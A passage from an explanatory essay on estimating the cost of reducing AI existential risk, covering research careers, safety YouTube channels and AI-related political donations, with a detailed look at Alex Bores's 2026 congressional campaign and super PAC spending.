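Here $p$ is the chance that the action causes a good event that wouldn't otherwise have happened, and $R$ is the risk that event removes. Similarly, $q$ is the chance that the action causes a bad event, and $H$ is the risk that event adds. If the action costs $C$ and you measure $V$ in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point of existential risk), then $C/V$ is the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point.

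Suppose someone gives $50,000 to a campaign for a law that would make AI companies let outsiders test their models. The money has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding whether the law passes, and the law would remove 20 basis points of risk. There is also a 1 in 5,000 chance that the campaign provokes a backlash that adds 10 basis points. Then

$$V = \frac{20}{1{,}000} - \frac{10}{5{,}000} = 0.018,$$

and a basis point costs $50,000/0.018, or about $2.8 million. Supporters of Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress, made an estimate of this general kind for donations to his campaign.

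Only the cost is easy to measure. Records of close elections or similar bills can help with $p$, but $R$ is a guess. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) points out that a randomised trial would need several copies of the world. It would be easier to test whether a programme achieves an intermediate result, such as a new law or a successful career. For example, a fellowship could compare the applicants it barely accepted with those it barely rejected. The harm terms are also guesses, and many estimates leave them out.

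Even a correct $p$ can mislead when people add up their results. If a law needs the work of 50 people, each of them can truthfully claim that it would have failed without them, and adding up their claims would give 50 laws instead of one. NunoSempere therefore recommends scaling each claim down roughly in proportion to the number of people needed.

### What should a basis point cost?

Linch, who had criticised the case for buying time, asked forum readers for a price per basis point in *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off*. Linch's own answer, a gut feeling based on existing grants, was $100 million to $1 billion. Another reader said $3.5 billion, and NunoSempere said more than $70 billion.

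He now thinks such answers mix up two questions. The $3.5 billion is roughly what it would cost to save 800,000 people, a ten-thousandth of humanity, through the health charities that save lives most cheaply. That figure helps a donor choose between AI safety and malaria. A donor who has already chosen AI safety needs to know the lowest price at which anyone can reduce the risk. NunoSempere compares this to buying headphones. A good pair is worth $6,000 or more to him, but he can get one for under $500, so paying $6,000 would be silly.

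He suggests two limits on what funders should pay to reduce existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). If the community could eliminate existential risk by spending all its money, it would pay about $5.4 million per basis point, so funders should readily fund anything cheaper. For the upper limit, he imagines the biggest project humanity could manage, employing 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and taking the risk from 100% to zero. That would cost about $3 billion per basis point, and he would quickly discard anything more expensive.

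The cost per basis point of risk reduction is easy to miscalculate. NunoSempere cites a model by the research group Rethink Priorities in which $8–20 billion reduces the risk by 0.6%, and converts this to $1.6–4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost should be $133–333 million per basis point.

### What is a researcher worth?

One early set of estimates used a smaller unit, the microdoom, which is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. A basis point is 100 microdooms. The forum writer who made these estimates assumed that AI safety had 350 workers, that 100,000 would be ideal, and that reaching the ideal would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points. If returns are logarithmic, one more worker removes

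$$\frac{0.20}{350 \times \ln 100{,}000} \approx 0.00005,$$

or about 49 microdooms. In a simpler model, going from 350 to 10,000 workers removes 10 percentage points in a straight line, and each new worker accounts for about 10 microdooms. In a third, the existing 350 workers have already removed 10 points between them, an average of 286 microdooms each.

That last figure is an average, so it is a poor guide to how much the next person to join would contribute. A commenter raised the same objection to an earlier estimate in *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (Taylor, 2022), which divided the whole field's chance of averting disaster by the number of people in it and so ignored diminishing returns. The commenter suggested assuming instead that each doubling of the total work removes a fixed percentage of the risk, perhaps 5–10%.

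NunoSempere also starts from the whole field. He assumes that the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%, and that it has 300 to 10,000 members, each costing $70,000–150,000 a year for three to seven years. He estimates a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of existential risk reduced. Using the geometric mean of each input range gives about $58 million. This is also an average for the whole field, and it leaves out any harm the community may have done.

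### One student's calculation

A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania made a much more detailed estimate in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026). The student was choosing between safety research and starting a company to give the profits away, and wanted a sceptical figure.

| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Attributed to the forecasting group Samotsvety, by mistake |
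| Career before AGI | 3.6 years | Graduation in 2029, AGI around 2033 |
| Output in that time | 1.7 years of an average researcher's work | Productivity of academics at Norwegian universities |
| Total work in the field | About 15,000 researcher-years | The student's estimate |
| Risk removed by each doubling of that total | 5% of the risk | The comment on Taylor's post |
| Share of the work nobody else would have done | 30% | The student's judgement |
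| People at stake | 90 billion | Birth rates, other extinction risks and a 50% chance that the catastrophe is permanent |
| Cost of saving a life another way | $4,000 | GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities |

The student concluded that the career was worth $13.6 million in donations to GiveWell's top charities. Someone would have to donate an average of $5.1 million a year to do as much good. This is more than $13.6 million spread over 3.6 years because the student thinks the chance that AGI will soon cure poverty or kill everyone reduces the value of a donation to GiveWell by about a quarter.

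The totals don't quite follow from the inputs. The reduction in risk should be

$$0.0075 \times 0.05 \times \frac{1.7}{15{,}000 \ln 2} \times 0.30 \approx 0.000000018,$$

which is 0.018 microdooms. Multiplied by 90 billion people and $4,000 each, it gives about $6.6 million, half the published figure.

The first row of the table contained a larger error. It gave Samotsvety's estimate as 0.75%, but a member of the group commented that the estimate was 25% and that even its most optimistic member's was above 0.75%. The student, who had used an AI model to find sources, couldn't work out where the 0.75% had come from. The correction makes the career 33 times as valuable, or about $170 million a year by the student's method. The student didn't correct the article but added a warning that other numbers were probably wrong too, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions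 imply.

The 5% and the 30% are the inputs with the least evidence. The student defended the 30% by noting that applications to MATS were growing by 80% a year and the number of working researchers by only 25%. That could just as well mean that more people are competing for each place, which would make each applicant easier to replace.

If both inputs are ten times too high, a doubling of research removes 0.5% of the risk and only 3% of the student's work is additional. The $5.1 million a year then falls to $51,000, which a well-paid software engineer could give. Using Samotsvety's actual estimate of the risk raises the figure to $1.7 million, which very few people could give. Changing the two untested guesses can therefore reverse the career advice, and correcting the risk estimate can reverse it again.

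Converted to the same unit, the estimates differ by a factor of more than 10,000:

| Estimate | Microdooms removed per person |
|---|---|
| Student's inputs, 0.75% risk | 0.02 |
| Student's inputs, 25% risk | 0.6 |
| NunoSempere, middle of each range | 0.8 |
| Early forum estimate, straight line | 10 |
| Early forum estimate, logarithmic returns | 49 |
| Early forum estimate, average member | 286 |

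The student's corrected figure and NunoSempere's are close, but probably by luck, since most of their inputs differ. The early estimates differ from both partly because they covered a whole career in a much smaller field and included work that someone else would have done.

The student chose GiveWell as the benchmark to persuade friends who doubted AI risk, but commenters wanted a comparison with other ways of reducing existential risk. Research and a new law would protect the same 90 billion people from the same catastrophe, so that number cancels out of the comparison.

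### Harm and wishful arithmetic

Michael Dickens, who built one of the models of how fast to spend, thought the biggest omission from the student's calculation was the chance that safety research does harm. He believes that much past research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. The student offered to assume a 90% chance that each doubling of safety staff cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. That lowers the benefit by only a fifth compared with assuming it always helps:

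$$0.9 \times 10\% - 0.1 \times 10\% = 8\%.$$

If the chance of harm is 40% and the harm is twice as large as the benefit, the result is −2%, and every extra researcher makes things worse. The harm terms can make the result negative, while the other inputs only change its size. Dickens wasn't sure the student's formula was right, but he thought it was more important that anyone starting a safety career could explain how past work did harm and how they would avoid doing the same.

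Even a calculation that includes harm may be too optimistic. At $58 million per basis point, the nurse in Ohio would save an expected 14 people now alive by giving $1,000 to research. The same amount given to GiveWell's charities would save an expected 0.25 lives. Karnofsky, who worked at GiveWell before he wrote his playbook, argued in 2011 that nobody should take such a result literally when most of the inputs are guesses, and that people should combine it with what they expected before doing the calculation.

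Suppose the nurse would have expected donations to research to do about as much good as GiveWell's, give or take a factor of 10, while her calculation is reliable only to within a factor of 100. If both errors follow a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, the calculation deserves a weight of

$$\frac{1^2}{1^2 + 2^2} = \frac{1}{5}.$$

The calculation estimated that research was 56 times as good, and her new best guess is $56^{1/5}$, or about twice as good. Her starting expectation is also a guess. If she had allowed for a factor of 100 of uncertainty in that as well, her new best guess would have been that research was more than seven times as good.

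### Measuring minutes instead

Some people avoid guessing at $R$ by stopping at something they can count. Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers*, compared ten video channels by the quality-adjusted minutes of viewing they produced per dollar. They multiplied the minutes watched by three factors:

- the importance of the audience, from 1 for an average person to perhaps a billion for an audience consisting only of the US president
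- how well the video gets its message across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, the best-known AI safety YouTuber
- how much the evaluator agrees with the message, from −1 to 1

The good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average global wage to watch would buy about 10 minutes, before any adjustment for quality, and advertising existing videos on YouTube would buy about 8. Donors can use these figures to compare channels, and would need a good reason to fund one that costs 20 times as much as its rivals for the same attention.

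The figures changed a lot once the creators saw them. Michaël Trazzi, who posts clips on TikTok, calculated 389 minutes per dollar for his channel, where the study had 18. He said the study had undercounted his viewing time by a factor of ten and put his costs at $24,000 when he had spent only $8,000. Abramovitch defended the higher cost because he was counting unpaid time for everyone, and he raised it to $26,000. Trazzi's viewing figures and Abramovitch's cost together give about 120 minutes per dollar. Miles found that the study had overestimated his funding and left out his appearances on another channel. By his count, it had underrated him by a factor of 12.5 to 14.8, although some of the cost he disputed was again for unpaid time.

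These mistakes are embarrassing, but they also count in the study's favour, because creators can check and correct figures for minutes and budgets in a way that nobody can for an estimate in microdooms.

Disagreements about quality were harder to settle. One commenter would rather have 100 million people watch two minutes than 4 million watch an hour. Abramovitch wasn't sure, but would prefer the hour if 5 or 6 million watched it. Drew Spartz, another creator, suggested looking at what advertisers pay, since they care whether viewers act on what they see. He said they pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip than for a view of a longer video.

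Another commenter compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the mosquito nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Minutes matter only if viewers later change jobs, give money or write to a legislator. Trazzi mentioned a video by the channel Siliconversations that got 80,000 views and led to about 2,000 emails to politicians. Emails are closer to the goal than minutes, though they can also have no effect.

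Donors also can't use the unit to choose between funding videos and research. At 200 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, videos would reduce risk at least as cheaply as research at $58 million per basis point if removing one basis point took less than about 12 billion of those minutes. That is about a minute and a half for every person on Earth, and donors can't tell from the study whether it would be enough. People have nevertheless started to use the unit for decisions. Mox justified a planned three-month fellowship for 20 video creators by citing about 120 viewer-minutes per dollar.

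### Why is there no GiveWell for AI safety?

A week before the study came out, Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell* whether anyone published estimates of how much a donation to each charity would reduce risk. Dickens answered that nobody could do this with anything like GiveWell's rigour. He said rough estimates were possible, but readers would disagree about the made-up inputs, and changing those would completely change the results. He still thought people should produce more rough estimates.

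Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell and then on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, pointed out that such estimates go out of date quickly. One study that GiveWell relies on took eight years from start to publication, but a type of AI research can come in and out of fashion within a few years, and a group that works with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. She also thought there were fewer small and medium-sized donors to use the results.

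Much of the relevant information is private. Austin Chen of Manifund said opinions about charities spread by word of mouth because the field is tight-knit. Few people can do the analysis well, and those who can must be willing to criticise people they know. Large funders have little reason to publish their assessments, since they will get their money anyway and publishing could bring them trouble. One of them, Longview Philanthropy, uses cost-effectiveness estimates but offers its advice to people who give more than $100,000 a year.

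*GiveWell for AI Safety* reports on an outsider's search for charities that were working on the safety of superhuman AI and openly seeking donations. In about 20 hours, its author found six but couldn't rank them. When a large funder hadn't supported one of the six, an outsider couldn't tell whether the funder had rejected it or had never received an application. A donor to that charity may be filling a funding gap or supporting work that better-informed people turned down.

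Even with more openness, people would still disagree about what helps. A group that campaigns for a pause looks excellent to someone who thinks alignment is hopeless, but harmful to someone who thinks a pause would let a careless developer take the lead. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, therefore suggested publishing a separate estimate for each worldview, showing what an extra million dollars would achieve if its assumptions were true. That seems more promising than a single ranking, because donors could at least see which assumption their choice depends on.

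The new attempts in 2026 haven't filled the gap. In April, Chen said Manifund wasn't preparing any more evaluations after the YouTube study, and mentioned that the project grantmaking.ai was looking for people to do such work on a large scale. The student's calculator appeared in the spring, and NunoSempere published his thresholds in July. But he had written them some years earlier, and he doubted he would still find the effort worthwhile, given how funders behave. Neither the calculator nor the thresholds show an ordinary donor which charity to choose.

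### A year of research against a year of policy work

Suppose someone can spend a year on either technical research or AI policy, and either would cost $100,000. At NunoSempere's prices of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, the year of research would remove between 0.008 and 5.6 microdooms.

I invented the policy figures for illustration. In the pessimistic case, a year of policy work has a 1 in 10,000 chance of deciding whether an AI safety law passes, and the law lowers the risk by 0.01 percentage points. In the optimistic case, the chance is 1 in 200 and the law lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points. For both kinds of work, I assume the harm is twice the gain in the pessimistic case and a tenth of the gain in the optimistic case.

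| Microdooms | Research, pessimistic | Research, optimistic | Policy, pessimistic | Policy, optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.008 | 5.6 | 0.01 | 10 |
| Harm | 0.016 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Net value | −0.008 | 5.0 | −0.01 | 9 |

The ranges overlap almost completely. Policy work has the higher maximum only because of the numbers chosen for it. If the highest estimate for the chance of deciding whether the law passes is 1 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 200, the maximum drops to 1.8, well below that of research. Nobody can tell from these figures which kind of work is better in general, or even be sure that either does more good than harm.

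The same arithmetic is more useful for narrower choices, where the least reliable guesses cancel out. Suppose two jobs involve the same bill, and one has ten times the chance of affecting the vote. That job is ten times as valuable whatever the law is worth, as long as its risk of causing a backlash is no more than ten times as high. Personal ability can matter as much. In one version of the early microdoom estimates, a tenth of the workers do 90% of the good, and someone at the 90th percentile removes 269 microdooms while the median worker removes 31. Someone who would be outstanding in one field and ordinary in the other could therefore do almost nine times as much good by choosing the right one. Trying both for a few months would teach them more about which field suits them than further calculation would.

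## What did political donations achieve in 2025 and 2026?

Alex Bores, the candidate AI safety donors most wanted to elect, lost. Two other candidates who had written state AI laws won seats in Congress. It's hard to say how much the donations changed any of these results. Bores's race is the most useful case because, eight months before the vote, a supporter published an estimate of what donations to him would achieve.

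Bores is a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly and a former software engineer. He sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the few bills aimed at catastrophic risks from AI. The version the legislature passed would have required developers who spend more than $100 million on training a model to follow a safety plan and report safety incidents to the state. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage. The governor signed a weaker version in December 2025.

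On 20 October 2025 Bores announced he was running for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to win the seat.

### The October estimate

Eric Neyman, who had written about political donations for several years, published his estimate on the same day. He gave Bores a 20% chance of winning and worked out how much a donation would add. Extra votes matter only if Bores would otherwise lose narrowly. In Neyman's simplest model, any winning margin from 0 to 30 percentage points was equally likely, so there was a 1 in 30 chance of a margin below one point. He gave Bores a two in three chance of being in the top two of such a race, and a one in two chance of then being the one just behind:

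$$\frac{1}{30} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{90} \approx 1.1\%.$$

A slightly more sophisticated model brought him to a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes out of about 90,000.

Neyman guessed that the campaign could gain one vote for every extra $300 it spent. The usual figure he had heard was $100, but he tripled it because advertising in New York is expensive and he expected the race to attract a lot of money. A thousand votes would cost $300,000 and have a 1.6% chance of deciding the election, or about $190,000 for each percentage point of that chance.

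Money given on the first day was worth more than that. A large first-day total persuades politicians and unions that a candidate is worth endorsing, and it can put off rivals. Neyman multiplied the value of launch-day gifts by 2.5, then took off a tenth because a well-funded Bores might provoke his opponents into spending more:

$$\frac{\$190{,}000}{2.5} \times \frac{10}{9} \approx \$85{,}000 \text{ per percentage point.}$$

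Next he estimated how much good a victory would do. He thought existential risk would be five percentage points lower if the US government made generally wise decisions about AI than if it made unwise ones. He attributed a tenth of that to Congress, guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI, and doubled the result because Bores might later hold a more powerful office:

$$5\% \times 10\% \times 2\% \times 2 = 0.02\%,$$

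or two basis points. Dividing 100 times $85,000 by two gives a price of $4.25 million per basis point. That is less than the $5.4 million at which NunoSempere thought funders should readily pay, and about a fourteenth of his middle estimate for the whole field.

The weakest number in the calculation is the estimate that Bores would have made Congress 2% better. Neyman described plausible ways Bores could have done this, such as getting a billion dollars for AI safety into a $7 trillion federal budget, or sponsoring a major safety law once Congress was willing to pass one. But if Bores would have made Congress only 0.2% better, the price rises to $42.5 million, and no election result could show which figure was right.

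The estimate of what a victory was worth also left out the possibility that it could do harm. One commenter thought humanity's best hope was a ban on developing the most advanced AI, and was troubled that Bores had presented safety rules as good for innovation. The commenter feared that if a ban became popular, Bores might resist it more firmly than an ordinary Democrat would. But the commenter had found only one such statement, and admitted that politicians are under pressure to talk that way.

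### A second opinion

Neyman became more enthusiastic as the year went on, and in December he wrote that a gift to Bores that month did about 25 times as much good as one to a standard AI safety charity, such as the Long-Term Future Fund. For donors who care only about preventing an AI takeover, he put the figure at about 10 times. He used the higher figure because he thought an honest and competent politician would also be valuable in a future where people stay in control.

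By December the launch-day bonus no longer applied, and a percentage point cost about $105,000, which works out to $5.25 million per basis point of risk removed. If these donations were ten times as effective as giving to a standard charity, the charity would need about $53 million to remove a basis point. NunoSempere's middle estimate was $58 million, but both figures rest on guesses, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

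In *Epistemic Spot Check* (2025), Michael Dickens checked the first half of the estimate and rebuilt the model with ranges in place of most of the single numbers. He thought its structure was very reasonable. In 15 minutes of searching, he found one study that put the cost of a vote at $145 in the 1990s and an experiment with campaign mail that implied an implausibly low cost. So he kept $300 as his central guess but put a wide range around it.

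Dickens's middle 50% range for the cost of raising the chance of victory by one percentage point was $36,000 to $380,000. He inferred that Neyman's range for gifts made after launch day was about $49,000 to $210,000. If a victory was worth two basis points, Dickens's range implies $1.8 million to $19 million per basis point. He did not re-estimate the value of a victory, and noted that donors cared most about the cost of preventing extinction, which was much harder to estimate. He also suspected that a 10% discount for provoking opponents was too low.

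### Why the price quadrupled

In November 2025, Leading the Future, a super PAC that favors light regulation of AI, named Bores as its first target. A super PAC is a political committee that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. By April 2026, it had spent about $2.5 million on ads attacking Bores.

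Neyman's *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026) argues that the attacks helped Bores, because reporters wanted to know why billionaires were so keen to stop a state legislator. By then, Neyman gave him a 30% chance of winning. But a $3,500 donation, the most one person could give for the primary, raised that chance by only a little over 0.01 percentage points, so each full point cost nearly $350,000.

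| Date of the gift | Cost of one percentage point | Price per basis point, if a win removes two |
|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2025 | $85,000 | $4.25 million |
| Later in 2025 | $105,000 | $5.25 million |
| April 2026 | About $350,000 | About $17.5 million |

Three changes explain the increase. Bores wouldn't publish another fundraising total before the vote, so a gift could no longer impress potential endorsers, and the price rose by a factor of 2.5. It rose by roughly another 2.5 because so much money was pouring into the race that each extra advertisement achieved less. The race also looked more likely to be close, which divided the price by about 1.5:

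$$\$85{,}000 \times \frac{2.5 \times 2.5}{1.5} \approx \$354{,}000.$$

Neyman still considered Bores the best available opportunity, partly because he now expected more from a victory. His friends in Washington had told him that members of Congress were being warned off AI safety for fear of Leading the Future. If Bores beat it, some of them might be more willing to take up the issue. Neyman didn't estimate the size of this effect, but if it doubled the value of a win, the April cost would fall to under $9 million per basis point. Even then, someone who read the October post and gave in April would have paid twice the October estimate for each basis point.

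Volunteers could do more than small donors. Neyman guessed that phoning or canvassing strangers would gain one vote for every 5 to 10 hours, and that talking to acquaintances in the district might gain one an hour. If the nurse in Ohio had spent her hundred spare hours phoning voters in Manhattan, she might have gained Bores 10 to 20 votes, while her $1,000 would have gained him one or two.

### The defeat

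Bores lost on 23 June 2026. PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026) gives Lasher, another Assembly member, 39.04% of the vote and Bores 35.01%, with 94% of the scanners reporting. If about 90,000 people voted, as Neyman had assumed, Bores lost by about 3,600 votes. At Neyman's April figure of $700 a vote, closing that gap would have cost another $2.5 million, and probably more, since each extra vote costs more than the last.

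Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026) reports that the former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million to help Lasher. The retiring congressman and the governor also backed Lasher, and much of the campaign was about Israel, so nobody can tell from the result how many votes the attack advertisements moved.

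Neyman's calculation allowed for about $2 million from the super PAC if a big launch drew it into the race, and left out outside spending supporting Bores. Dickens was right to be suspicious of that part of the calculation. But small donors probably didn't provoke most of the $8 million, because the RAISE Act had already made Bores an obvious target.

### What can one loss show?

A forecaster who gives a candidate a 30% chance expects him to lose seven times out of ten, so the defeat is weak evidence against the forecast. Suppose a donor had thought it equally likely that Bores's true chance was 30% and that it was 5%. After the loss, the probability that 30% was right is

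$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.70}{0.5 \times 0.70 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 42\%.$$

Bores's loss should make the donor only a little less confident in Neyman. A win would have been much stronger evidence, because it should have made the same donor 86% sure of the higher figure.

The vote shares are slightly better evidence. In October Neyman guessed that Lasher would get 35% and Bores 25%. Bores got ten points more than Neyman guessed, so he was a serious candidate and donors hadn't overestimated his popularity. But the result can't confirm the price of a vote, because nobody knows how Bores would have done with less money. Bores also won't be in Congress, so nobody will learn what he would have done there.

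Donors would need many estimates like this to test them properly. If a forecaster gives each of 20 candidates a 30% chance of winning, about six should win. If only one does, donors would have good reason to use a different forecaster.

The result does reveal an omission in Neyman's estimate of two basis points, which made no deduction for the good that a rival might do. Stan notes that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. A donation to Bores could therefore only buy the difference between the good the two men would do. If Lasher does a quarter of the good that Bores would have done, the launch-day cost rises from $4.25 million to about $5.7 million per basis point.

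The campaign also had unexpected effects on Leading the Future's donors. According to a November Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit, Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift to the group after massive protests from OpenAI employees about the Bores race. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, distanced himself from it in October. Leading the Future defeated Bores, its first target, but lost three times as much in promised money as it had spent to defeat him. It's unclear how much credit Bores's donors deserve, since the employees might have objected to the attacks even if his campaign had raised less money.

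### November's results

Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel both won seats in the House of Representatives on 3 November. Wiener, a California state senator, wrote SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed, and SB 53, which became law. Rutinel was the architect of Colorado's AI law. Public First supported both candidates. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener.

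Neyman had also recommended Wiener. Two days after Bores's launch, he rated a gift to Wiener about 75% as good as a launch-day gift to Bores, mainly because Nancy Pelosi, whose seat Wiener was running for, hadn't yet said whether she would retire. She announced her retirement soon afterwards. A donor who had split $7,000 equally between Bores and Wiener would have backed one winner and one loser. That is a good record for long shots, but two races are far too few to prove skill.

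Leading the Future seems to have done better overall, but it gave to many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won (85%), with two races still uncalled, compared with 10 of 17 for Public First (59%).

A high success rate can mean little if a super PAC mostly backs candidates who are already likely to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency companies' super PAC, claimed a success rate of about 92%. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, Molly White (2026) found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

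Spending on safe seats can still make sense for a group that mostly wants to stop laws. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so a few grateful legislators may be enough to block or weaken it. But candidates don't always side with the groups that backed them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

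### Did the money do it?

Democrats did very well in the 2026 elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes them winning in places that had looked out of reach, including Texas and South Carolina. Two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost in a state Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

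The national swing probably mattered more than AI money in the closest races. In a tally Stan cites of those races, most Republicans backed by either side's AI money lost. Public First's Republicans did badly while its Democrats did well, although the same network funded both. If AI money had decided these races, a candidate's sponsor should have predicted the result better than their party did.

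The swing toward Democrats matters more for Rutinel than for Wiener. Rutinel won Colorado's 8th District, which either party can win, so he may owe his seat to a year in which Democrats won almost everywhere. San Francisco would have elected a Democrat in any year. Donations to Wiener could have decided which Democrat won, but so could his years as the city's state senator. A fair test would compare the candidates who received AI money with similar candidates who didn't, in districts that swung equally far.

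Primaries give clearer evidence of what donations achieve, because a swing to the Democrats can't favour one Democrat over another. In North Carolina, Representative Valerie Foushee narrowly beat a progressive challenger in March with the help of more than $1.6 million from a Public First committee. The race was so close that the money could easily have made the difference. By the summer, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Bores was the only one of Public First's candidates in 11 races to have lost. That record may overstate the effect of the money, because it doesn't separate out candidates who were already ahead.

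Voters had also turned against AI without help from donors. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear those voters more than the industry's money. If he's right, candidates who want regulation will need less protection from super PACs, and further donations to these candidates may achieve less than Neyman's figures suggest.

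### How much did they spend?

Reports of the total range from $50 million to $250 million, mostly because they count different things. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports how much Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised by April. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) uses federal records to add up what both networks spent on primaries. Stan relies on White's tracker of House and Senate races, and NDTV Profit relies partly on what Public First says about itself.

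| Amount | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $50.7 million | Both networks' spending on primaries | Sledge |
| $79 million | AI super PACs' spending on 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $117 million | At least $54 million by Leading the Future plus over $63 million by Public First | NDTV Profit |
| Over $140 million | Money raised by Leading the Future and its affiliates, spent or not | Axios |
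| $250 million | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together | White |

White attributes $170 million of the $250 million to cryptocurrency, which leaves $80 million for AI, close to the $79 million figure. The gap between $79 million and $117 million is harder to explain. Leading the Future spent about $27 million on primaries and $10 million on the general election, so about $17 million of its $54 million went elsewhere. State races such as Florida's account for part of that, and salaries, general advertising and transfers to other groups could account for the rest. Citation Needed, which runs the tracker, warns that these networks move money between their own committees, which makes it easy to count the same dollar twice.

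By any of these counts, a large share of the money was spent on one candidate's race. Sledge found that $21.3 million of the $50.7 million spent on primaries was for or against Bores. Public First devoted nearly a quarter of its budget to a single candidate who lost.

### What a donation can cost the donor

US political donations are public, so employers can look them up. Neyman believed that the Trump administration had applied loyalty tests to applicants for some federal jobs and was probably also holding donations to Democrats against people. This matters most to people who hope to work on AI policy in government, who are also the most likely to hear about a candidate like Bores.

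He worked out when the risk was worth taking. He put the chance that the current administration or a later one would discriminate in this way at 50%. If one did, a donation would cost a technical researcher a job they would otherwise have got 20% of the time, which makes 10% overall. Let $p$ be the chance that the donor will want a government job, and $r$ the good they would do in it as a fraction of the good Bores would do in Congress. Neyman valued the habit of giving $7,000 to Bores and to the rare later candidates who were as promising at 0.2% of a Bores victory. So a technical researcher should give if

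$$0.10 \times p \times r < 0.002, \quad \text{or } p \times r < 2\%.$$

If the researcher has a 10% chance of wanting such a job and $r$ is 3%, the product is 0.3%, and the researcher should give. Neyman thought policy researchers faced twice the risk, so the limit on their product is 1%. A policy researcher who is 60% likely to apply and has the same $r$ has a product of 1.8% and should keep the money.

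A $250 donation leaves the same kind of public record as a $7,000 one but does about a twenty-eighth of the good, so Neyman advised people in AI safety with no history of giving to Democrats to give a lot or nothing. By his figures, waiting was almost as bad as giving little. A $3,500 gift in April improved Bores's chances about an eighth as much as a $7,000 gift on launch day, and it was just as visible on the donor's record.

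One commenter thought these worries were paranoid, arguing that hardly anyone looks up other people's donations and that JD Vance became vice-president after calling Trump an idiot. Another replied that federal hiring is a special case. Vance is also a poor comparison for a junior policy analyst, who has much less to offer in return for forgiveness. Permanent residents may have more to lose than a job. Neyman estimated a 1–2% chance that donating to Democrats would stop someone from becoming a citizen, which is small but frightening for a person who has built a life in the country.

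Of the $7,000 maximum donation, $3,500 was for a general election that Bores never reached, and campaigns have to refund that part. Neyman had pointed out in October that this made the second $3,500 a bargain, since it added to the first-day total and would probably be refunded. He also warned that refunds can be slow, as one losing campaign had taken nine months to arrange his.

### Does the money serve Anthropic?

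Fortune (2026) described the Bores race as a fight between Anthropic's side of the industry and OpenAI's, and concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their millions. Critics on the left suspect that AI safety campaigners are working for the industry. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Senator Bernie Sanders, has accused the established AI safety groups of being comfortable with AI development and of spending money against people who want to pause it. A commenter on Neyman's update thought this was unfair and pointed out that Shakir liked Bores.

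Anthropic does have something to gain. A law requiring safety plans would cost it little, because it already writes them, and would cost more for rivals that don't. A network that depends on Anthropic's goodwill also has an obvious reason not to back candidates who would shut down the development of the most advanced AI, including Anthropic's. For someone who shares MIRI's view that only a halt would be enough, Public First may be helping to elect the wrong candidates.

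The direct evidence is mixed. Sledge reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. The company gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that none of it was spent on elections. That condition is weaker than it sounds, because the nonprofit could use Anthropic's money for its other work and free up other donations for campaigning. A safety law would bind Anthropic too, though, and could be a good law even if the company wanted it for selfish reasons. Bores had also pushed the RAISE Act through the legislature before Public First existed.

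Voters will get better evidence when Congress considers a rule that would hurt Anthropic, such as a limit on how powerful a model anyone may train, and Public First's ten winners have to take a position on it. Until then, a donor who distrusts the network can give directly to a candidate, whose campaign may accept at most $3,500 per election from any individual.

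## Does contacting or briefing legislators change policy?

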